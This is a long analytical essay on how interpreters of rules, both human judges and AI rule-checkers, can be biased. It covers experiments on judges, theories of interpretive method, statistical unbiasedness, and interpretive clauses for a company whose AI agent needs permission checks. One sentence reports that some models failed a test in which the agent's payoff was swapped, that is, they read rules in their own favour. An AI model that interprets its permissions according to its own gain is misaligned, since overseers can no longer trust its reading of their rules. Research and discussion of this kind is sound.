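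Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, think voting records are weak evidence of bias because the cases that reach a court are not a random sample and some laws properly require a judge to make moral judgments. They therefore ran an experiment with 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

Participants ruled on two invented cases. In the first, a law banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for migrants crossing illegally, and the other half read that the defendants were construction workers who would drink it while building a border fence.

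In the second case, a police officer gave out information he knew was confidential, without knowing that the law prohibited this. The statute punished officials who "knowingly violate" the prohibition, so participants had to decide whether his ignorance of it was a defense. He gave the information either to a family-planning center that offered free information on birth control and abortion services or to a religious center that counseled women on alternatives to abortion.

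The identity of the workers or the center did not affect what the words meant, so these were counterfactual tests. After the two cases, participants said how far they agreed with four statements, such as one that society would be better off if wealth were distributed more equally. The researchers used the answers to place each participant on two scales of political and cultural values. They put the statements last so that thinking about politics wouldn't influence the rulings.

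Members of the public tended to rule for whichever side suited their values. But according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, a blog post about the study, judges with different values agreed that the water containers didn't break the law and that the officer did, whichever version they read. Lawyers ruled much like the judges. Law students were biased in the same way as the public, though somewhat less.

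When participants rated the risks of climate change, legalizing marijuana and other disputed matters, the judges split along the same lines as the public. This counts against the explanation that judges did better on the legal questions simply because they were less partisan people. They apparently kept their values out of legal questions but not out of others. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, which they say lawyers develop as training and experience teach them to recognize familiar types of case and notice the features that matter in each.

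This is good evidence that experienced lawyers can resist political values when they read a statute, so the slopes for first-year students may not apply to them. It is weaker evidence that training is the cause, because the researchers compared people who had already chosen different careers. The study also covers only two legal problems. The judges may have found it easy to ignore the parties' politics because questions about what "knowingly" covers are routine for them.

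In this experiment, a panel of judges would probably have given the same verdict in both versions of each case, while a public panel's verdict could have depended on who sat on it. That makes judges a more stable baseline, but the experiment didn't test whether they were following the words, the drafters' intent or something else. Their agreement also doesn't show that ordinary readers would have understood the law the same way.

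### When the interpreter sympathizes with someone

Judges seem to resist politics better than they resist sympathy for a person. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz describes an earlier experiment in which judges decided whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counted as forging an identification document. Their answers depended partly on whether the immigrant was working for a drug cartel or trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. But another experiment found that irrelevant sympathies had no influence on 61 federal judges deciding an ordinary car accident case.

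Katz tested whether a choice of baseline could reduce the effect. He randomly assigned participants to follow the plain meaning of the text, to follow what the legislature would have intended, or to consider which policy would be most reasonable. They decided four cases, each with a sympathetic and an unsympathetic version. In one case, the law compensated airline passengers if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late. The plane left the gate 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In the sympathetic version, the crew's negligence caused the delay, and a passenger who seldom complained suffered badly from it. In the unsympathetic version, bad weather caused the delay, which barely inconvenienced a habitual complainer.

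Katz ran the experiment with 300 laypeople and again with 339 legal practitioners in Israel. The table shows how much the share of participants who ruled for the person differed between the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions. The practitioners' figures cover only the two cases in which sympathy significantly affected their rulings.

| Instruction | Laypeople, four cases | Practitioners, two cases |
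|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | −1.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Legislature's intention | 21.7 points | 25.0 points |
| Policy | 26.4 points | 27.9 points |

The plain-meaning instruction nearly eliminated the effect among laypeople and greatly reduced it among practitioners. The difference between plain meaning and intention was only marginally significant for practitioners in those two cases. The gaps for intention and policy didn't differ significantly in either group. Because Katz assigned both the instructions and the versions at random, his results are stronger evidence of causation than the slopes from the student survey.

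His findings can be reconciled with that survey, in which students' judgments of ordinary meaning followed their preferences about as closely as their judgments of drafters' intent did, because the two studies measured different influences. Someone who reads only the words "commencement of flight" has little reason to consider whether the passenger is likable. But a student who thinks drug dealers deserve longer sentences brings that opinion to every statute about drug dealers, and it may affect what the words seem to mean. Katz's participants also first had to pass a short test on their assigned method, which may have made them follow it more carefully.

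Some of the effect under the other two instructions may have been legitimate. A legislature might well have wanted to compensate a passenger for a crew's negligence but not for bad weather, and a sensible policy might do the same. Katz therefore asked the practitioners to explain their decisions. Few mentioned the details he had varied, which suggests that most were unaware of the influence, although he accepts that some may have noticed it and left it out of their explanations. He excluded those who did mention the details from the figures above.

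Participants who followed the plain meaning generally agreed with one another less than those who followed intention or policy. A company that adopted plain meaning might therefore get an interpreter that is less influenced by who benefits but still gives unpredictable verdicts in disputed cases.

Katz asked people about drafters' intent without giving them any evidence of it, and so did Farnsworth and colleagues. Participants had to imagine what the drafters wanted, so their own wishes could easily influence their answers. The company's interpreter would have the rule's announcement, earlier versions and perhaps a drafter to ask, which could make intent much harder to distort. But a long record could also make intent easier to distort, because an interpreter would have more passages to choose from and could pick the ones it likes.

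The company can find out by combining these designs. It would give its interpreter the same disputed edits under each baseline's instructions, with and without the drafters' notes, and vary who benefits or what the agent stands to gain. To vary the agent's gain, it could use Choi and colleagues' payoff swap, which some models failed. The baseline whose verdicts change least is the hardest for that interpreter to bend. The company would then have to check those verdicts against the verdicts of real drafters or readers.

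## Whether the choice of baseline can itself be neutral

Experiments can show which baseline an interpreter finds hardest to distort, but someone still has to decide whether that is a good reason to adopt it. The drafters would have permitted 45 of the company's 100 disputed actions, ordinary readers 70 and the panel 60. An interpreter that permits 60 is therefore lenient by the drafters' baseline, strict by the ordinary readers' and neither by the panel's, so whoever picks the baseline also picks the verdict. Nobody would have to pick if the concept of interpretation itself required one of these baselines.

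### Sunstein's argument that no method is built in

In *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is* (2015), Sunstein argues that the concept of interpretation doesn't require any particular method of interpreting. He writes about the US Constitution but says the same analysis applies to statutes.

Sunstein begins with people who think interpreting a text simply means finding out what its author intended. One of them, Larry Alexander, compares reading the Constitution to reading a letter from one's mother or a spouse's shopping list. Sunstein agrees that people usually read messages this way, but he thinks they do so because it works. Someone who ignores what a friend meant by "my favorite restaurant" won't find her there, and an employee who ignores what a supervisor meant won't do what the supervisor wanted. These are good reasons to look for intentions in conversation and at work, but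 they may not apply to a constitution.

Sunstein then points out that many lawyers interpret texts without looking for intentions. Justice Holmes wrote that "we ask only what the statutes mean", and Justice Scalia thought that a bridegroom who says "I do" while privately meaning "I do not" has still said that he consents to the marriage. Scalia was an originalist, someone who thinks judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning or the intentions behind it. Originalists disagree about which of the two matters, and Sunstein takes this as a sign that the idea of interpretation requires neither. The disagreement is good evidence that lawyers use "interpretation" for both, but it doesn't prove Sunstein's point, since one side could be misusing the word.

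Other methods also qualify. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared a judge to someone writing the fifth chapter of a novel whose first four chapters are by other people. The writer has to continue their story, but should also try to make the novel good. Sunstein accepts this as one way of interpreting, but not the only one. Someone looking for an author's intention, for example, is trying to establish a fact and may not care whether the result makes the law better.

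The idea of interpretation excludes some things. A judge who ignores the text isn't interpreting it, and "speech" can't mean "ketchup". But several methods remain, and Sunstein concludes that anyone who favors one must defend it by its consequences. For the Constitution, that means showing that the method would make the constitutional order better.

Sunstein divides the drawbacks of a method into decision costs, the burdens of reaching a decision, and error costs, the harm from bad outcomes. Courts could save a lot of effort by upholding every law that doesn't clearly violate the Constitution, but they would also uphold some very unjust laws. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the institutions. He imagines one society with a fair legislature and judges who often blunder, and another with trustworthy judges and a legislature that violates people's rights. Courts should defer to the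 legislature only in the first. The company's choice could depend on similar facts. If its checker understands everyday words but is bad at guessing what people were trying to achieve, ordinary meaning may be the better baseline.

### Counting errors before choosing a baseline

Choosing a baseline by its error costs is difficult because people need a standard for which outcomes are errors. If the company counts as errors the verdicts that the drafters would reject, drafters' intent will obviously do best. Sunstein concedes that reasonable people disagree about what counts as an error, and that some arguments about method are really about this.

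His partial answer is that people agree about some outcomes. Nearly everyone would object to a method that was inconsistent with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court decision against racial segregation in schools. The company can use clear cases in the same way. If everyone there agrees that an agent must never merge the entries of two different customers without approval, a baseline that permits such a merge has a problem. But clear cases eliminate only the baselines that get them wrong, and the remaining ones may still lead to different results on whether an agent may merge two entries for the same person.

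Another response is to leave values out and treat interpretation as a question of fact. Lawrence Solum separates interpretation, which discovers what a text means as language, from construction, which gives that meaning legal effect. Someone who finds the word "deer" in a letter from centuries ago will ask what it meant at the time, whatever their own values. Sunstein calls this a reasonable way to use the word "interpretation", but says the definition can't settle what judges should do. Facts about language don't determine whether judges should apply "equal protection" as people understood it when it was adopted or decide for themselves what equality requires.

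This seems right, and it applies to all the evidence on the baselines. A survey can establish that most of the staff would permit 70 of the disputed actions, but not that the company should hold its agent to the staff's reading.

### Where Urbina disagrees

Several legal scholars, including Ekins, object that Sunstein leaves judges free to choose whichever method gives the results they like. In *It Doesn't Matter What "Interpretation" Is*, a review of a later book in which Sunstein develops the argument, Urbina (2024) thinks these critics are mistaken. He agrees with Sunstein that interpreters must choose a method and should do so for normative reasons, meaning reasons about what is just, useful or required of them. But he objects that Sunstein restricts the choice too much.

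Sunstein's approach has two steps. The interpreter first discards any method that doesn't count as interpretation, then picks the best of the rest. Urbina would drop the first step. He imagines a judge choosing among a method that achieves justice in the particular case, one that makes the law more certain, and one that serves democracy. The judge then decides that the democratic method isn't really interpretation. It serves democracy as well as it did before, so the reason for choosing it is just as strong. If it was the best option, the judge should still use it, even if it has to be called something else.

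Suppose an agent weighs only the real consequences of an edit and would do the same if someone deleted the rule. Sunstein could reject this method because it isn't interpretation. Urbina would require the company to give a better reason, such as that it wrote the rule because it didn't trust the agent to judge harm. Both would probably reject the method, and Sunstein thinks that requiring a method to be interpretation excludes none of the main theories. Urbina's version is still an improvement because it makes people give their actual reasons. He argues that judges should take responsibility for their choice of method and not blame it on the meaning of a word.

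Urbina develops this view in *Reasons for Interpretation* (2024), where he claims that only normative reasons can ultimately justify the choice. Other facts matter only when a value makes them relevant. For example, if courts handle legislative records badly, that counts against a method that relies on those records, but only because people want courts to do their job well. Since circumstances change, he also thinks it is unreasonable to commit to one method for every situation and institution. This would support letting a company read a rule leniently at a disciplinary hearing and strictly in an agent's permission check. Varying the baseline also makes leans harder to compare, because an interpreter measured against one baseline in March and another in April may appear to have changed when it hasn't.

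If Sunstein and Urbina are right, nobody can choose a baseline without preferring some values to others. Someone who chooses ordinary meaning because it gives people fair notice puts fair notice ahead of the drafters' authority to decide what the rule requires, though she can still be disinterested and impartial.

### Whether lean exists without a baseline

The choice of baseline is hard to avoid because an interpreter has no lean without one. Lean is the number of disputed actions the interpreter permits minus the number the baseline permits. An interpreter that permits 60 of 100 disputed actions could have a lean anywhere from −40, if the baseline permits all of them, to +60, if it permits none.

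Fifty is just another baseline, and a poor one, though it might look like a natural zero because it is halfway between permitting everything and forbidding everything. Measured from 50, the interpreter that permits 60 would be lenient by 10. Suppose the company then adds 100 actions that everyone agrees the rule permits, and the interpreter permits all of them. It now permits 160 of 200, which is 60 above the halfway point, even though it has made no new mistakes.

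Some comparisons make sense without a baseline. An interpreter that permits 60 actions is 10 actions more lenient than one that permits 50, because the baseline cancels out, as it did in the test with the noon deadline. But which is closer to neutral depends on the baseline. The one that permits 50 is closer to the drafters' 45, and the one that permits 60 is closer to the ordinary readers' 70.

An interpreter can also be too lenient, or too strict, by every proposed baseline. One that permits 80 actions is more lenient than the drafters, the ordinary readers and the panel, so people who disagree about the baseline can agree that it is lenient. They would still disagree about whether it permits 10 actions too many or 35.

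The same reasoning applies to the choice of baseline. Choosing the drafters' reading is strict only relative to an alternative, such as choosing the panel's. To show that the choice is neutral, we would need another baseline for judging baselines.

### Unbiasedness in statistics

Statisticians define bias precisely, which might seem to offer a way around this. They usually call an estimator (a procedure for estimating an unknown quantity from data) unbiased if its estimates are correct on average, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

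In 1951, the statistician Lehmann proposed a more general definition. As *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015) notes, it takes account of the loss function, which is a formula for how bad each possible error is. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $\delta$ the estimate and $\ell(\theta, \delta)$ the loss. The estimator is unbiased in Lehmann's sense if

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell(\theta, \delta)] \le \mathbb{E}_\theta[\ell(\theta', \delta)] \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } \theta'$$

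Here $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the estimates the procedure might produce when $\theta$ is the true value, and $\theta'$ is any value the quantity could have had. Nitzan, Routtenberg and Tabrikian (2018), in *Cramér-Rao Bound for Constrained Parameter Estimation Using Lehmann-Unbiasedness*, explain that an unbiased estimator is on average closest to the true value, as measured by the loss function. If the loss is squared error, Lehmann's definition becomes the usual one.

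The same estimator can be biased under a different loss function. Suppose the company wants to know how many of the 100 disputed actions its panel would permit, and the true number is 60. Its estimator gives 55 two-thirds of the time and 70 the rest of the time.

| Possible value | Average squared distance from the estimates | Average absolute distance from the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 75 | 5 |
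| 60 (the true value) | 50 | 6.7 |

The estimates average 60, so when the true number is 60 the method is unbiased in the usual sense, and using squared error as the loss gives the same result. But if the loss is the absolute size of the error, the estimates are closer on average to 55 than to 60. The method is then biased, because the definition must hold for every true value. Under this loss function, an estimator is unbiased when the true value is the median of its estimates, and the median here is 55.

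The loss function can also penalize errors in one direction more than errors in the other. Suppose that overestimating the number of permitted actions is nine times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount, because overestimating would lead the company to set its checker too leniently. Lehmann's definition then implies that an unbiased estimator must be too low about 90% of the time. Most people would call such an estimator very cautious, but it is unbiased for that loss.

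Researchers use this flexibility. *UMVUE-Type Estimators under Bregman Losses* (2026) derives two different conditions for unbiasedness from two related loss functions. Nitzan and colleagues study problems in which the unknown quantities must satisfy known constraints, and they find the existing conditions for unbiasedness too strict for commonly used estimators. They derive a looser definition from Lehmann's, and in their simulations a widely used estimator is unbiased by that definition. *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* mentions another generalization, from 1983, which depends on how likely each possible value was before anyone saw the data.

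So even statisticians have to choose a loss function before they can call something unbiased. Someone who borrows Lehmann's definition to test a rule interpreter also has to choose a target, because the definition assumes that there is a true value. The number of actions that the panel would permit has a true value, since the company could ask the whole panel. But people disagree about whether the panel, the drafters or ordinary readers determine how many actions the rule permits.

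### Averaging the baselines

A company that can't decide between the baselines might combine them. The mean of 45, 70 and 60 is 58.3, so an interpreter that permits 60 would be lenient by 1.7. The median is 60, so the same interpreter would have a lean of zero.

The choice between the mean and the median is again a choice of loss function. The mean minimizes the total squared distance from the three counts, and the median minimizes the total absolute distance. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a guide to statistical reasoning, explains that absolute error is less sensitive to outliers. If the drafters would have permitted only 15 actions, the mean would fall to 48.3 but the median would stay at 60. Someone who thinks the drafters' unusual strictness should count will prefer the mean, while someone who suspects the drafters misunderstood the question will prefer the median. A cautious company might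 instead choose 57.5, halfway between the lowest and highest counts, because it minimizes the largest distance from any of the three.

The company also has to set weights. Even with equal weights, the measured lean depends on how someone has divided up the list of baselines. Two ways of counting the drafters' votes gave 45 and 35 permissions. If the company lists these as separate baselines, the mean of the four counts is 52.5 and the interpreter is lenient by 7.5. If it instead lists the three versions of ordinary meaning separately, with 80, 70 and 50 permissions, the mean of the five counts is 61 and the interpreter is strict by 1. With the original three baselines and freely chosen weights, the company could produce any lean between −10 and +15.

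An average also doesn't determine which actions are permitted, so an agent that has to merge two customer entries or leave them alone can't use the number 58.3. The company could instead permit each action that at least two of the three baselines permit. But the three counts don't determine how many actions would pass. The number could be as low as 38, if 37 actions were permitted by all three baselines and nearly all the others by only one, or as high as 87, if almost every permitted action were permitted by exactly two. The interpreter that permits 60 could then be lenient by as many as 22 actions or strict by as many as 27.

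Averaging makes the most sense when the numbers are imperfect measurements of the same thing, such as surveys of three random samples of the staff. The baselines measure different things, and a company that compromises on a count of 58 respects neither the drafters' authority nor the readers' claim to fair notice. Averaging does limit how far off the company can be if one of the three counts is the right target, which is a reasonable aim if it has no idea which one. But a company that has thought about what its rule is for will usually have some idea.

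### Choosing before the cases are known

The company could instead focus on how it chooses the baseline. Suppose it asks an outside lawyer, who gains nothing from a strict or a lenient agent, to choose one before anyone has seen the disputed actions. She can't pick the one that gets a particular salesperson out of trouble or makes a particular interpreter look good. Judges have usually already seen the dispute when they decide whether a text is clear.

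Even without knowing the cases, she may know that the drafters are generally stricter than the staff, and therefore which baseline will make the agent look more lenient. If she also believes that AI agents need more restraint, she may choose drafters' intent for that reason. She would still be disinterested, but someone who knew her views could have predicted the result.

The company could tell her less, but she needs some of this information to choose well. Sunstein argues that the best method depends on how much harm mistakes do and who is likely to make them. She can't judge this without knowing whether the records contain delivery notes or medical histories, or whether the drafters are available to answer questions. The company should hide the names of the people involved and the number of actions that each baseline would permit. It should tell her what kinds of action the agent takes,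 how well the agent understands the rule and how much harm its mistakes could do.

Even a fair procedure can produce a bad choice. The company could choose between drafters' intent and ordinary meaning by tossing a coin years before the first disputed edit. The choice would be impartial, but if the coin landed on ordinary meaning, that would be no reason to think ordinary meaning is the better baseline.

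Urbina makes a similar distinction in replying to critics who worry about judges' freedom. He thinks his three-year-old daughter should eat what her parents and teachers tell her to eat, without weighing nutrition and cost herself. Both still bear on what she should eat, so he would be using his authority badly if he gave her only fries. Similarly, there may be good reasons to make judges follow a single method rather than choose their own, but whether that method is a good one is a separate question.

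The interpreter should follow the baseline that the outside lawyer chose, because it would be worse for each interpreter to choose its own. She should write down her reasons, because others can still argue that she chose badly and need those reasons to do so.

She should also be able to change her mind. If Urbina is right that the best method depends on circumstances, a baseline that suited a small sales team may not suit the company once the agent has access to payment records. The company could have her review the choice every year and apply any change only to later actions. That would let it learn from experience without changing the baseline to escape a result it didn't like.

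### Letting the rulebook name its baseline

Drafters can choose the baseline themselves by adding an interpretive clause, which is a rule about how to read the other rules. Sunstein thinks judges would have to follow such instructions if the Constitution contained them. It doesn't, so judges have to get their method from somewhere else.

That source could be other law. The legal scholars William Baude and Stephen Sachs argue that a legal system has its own law of interpretation. As Urbina reports their view, legal systems often adopt artificial rules of interpretation, which are law whether or not they capture what a text meant. On this view, people should therefore settle disputes about method with legal arguments rather than general theories of meaning.

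An interpretive clause suits a company because its drafters have the authority to say how they want their rules read. It also moves the choice of baseline from the interpreter to people whom others can question about it, and it lets staff know in advance which baseline applies. But it doesn't make the choice neutral, because a sales manager who expects ordinary readers to be more lenient than the other drafters can propose a clause that requires ordinary meaning.

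How much a clause settles depends on its wording. The table shows how four possible versions affect the interpreter that permits 60 actions, using all the counts from the earlier examples.

| Interpretive clause | Number of actions the baseline could permit | Lean of an interpreter that permits 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35, 45, 50, 60, 70 or 80 | −20 to +25 |
| "Follow the ordinary meaning." | 50, 70 or 80 | −20 to +10 |
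| "Follow what the drafters meant." | 35 or 45 | +15 to +25 |
| "Follow the reading that most of the staff would give the whole rule." | 70 | −10 |

"Follow the ordinary meaning" sets a baseline but leaves open how many readers have to agree, so the company still can't tell whether the interpreter is lenient or strict. "Follow what the drafters meant" leaves open how to count the drafters' votes, but the interpreter is lenient by either count. The last clause gives a single number because it specifies which readers matter, how many of them must agree and how much of the text they should see.

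### When the clause needs interpreting

An interpretive clause consists of words, so it can be unclear just as any other rule can. Sunstein mentions this in a parenthesis, and Urbina describes how a skeptic could turn it into an objection to Baude and Sachs. If people need a method to work out what a law means, they also need one to work out what a law of interpretation means. Another law could specify that method, but that law would need interpreting too, and so on without end.

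A clause can't avoid this by applying to itself. If interpreters read "Follow the ordinary meaning" according to its ordinary meaning, they must follow ordinary meaning. If they read "Follow what the drafters meant" as the drafters meant it, they must follow what the drafters meant. Both clauses support themselves, so self-support is no reason to prefer either.

The dispute over American law shows that the problem is practical, because scholars disagree about which method the same legal system requires. Baude and Sachs think that the US law of interpretation supports a form of originalism. According to Urbina, Sunstein agrees that they are right to draw attention to the legal rules judges have endorsed for reading the Constitution, but he denies that those rules make the system originalist.

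Adding more instructions can also create conflicts. Most of the real disputes in Martínez's survey depended on two canons that supported opposite readings. A company that told its interpreter to follow both the ordinary meaning and the purpose of each rule would have the same conflict over a truck that someone wants to use as a war memorial, and the interpreter would have to decide which instruction matters more. The drafters can prevent this by ranking the instructions. Soames, for example, puts meaning before purpose, with exceptions for cases such as vagueness and absurdity. But the interpreter then has to decide what is too vague or absurd.

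A clause can be useful even though, as the regress shows, no clause can remove every doubt. Most applications of a clause are easy, as Hart thought most applications of any rule are. Everyone at the company would agree that "Follow the reading that most of the staff would give the whole rule" excludes the sales manager's private opinion, even if they disagree about whether "staff" includes contractors. Suppose a clause settles 80 of the 100 disputed actions, and a note on how to read the clause settles 80% of the remaining 20, leaving four. No number of further notes would be certain to settle everything, but the company may reasonably decide to leave those four unsettled.

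This works only if each instruction is clearer than the text it explains. An instruction like "Read every rule reasonably" could produce more disagreement than it removes. Encouragingly, the five language models that He and colleagues tested as judges usually agreed more when they had the same interpretive instruction. A company can check its own clause by asking several people to apply its rules to the same actions, some with the clause and some without.

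The company can also name someone to decide the cases the clause leaves open. The instructions she gives may need interpreting, like any others. But if she is asked whether the agent may merge two particular entries, she can answer yes or no, and nobody needs a theory of interpretation to understand her answer.
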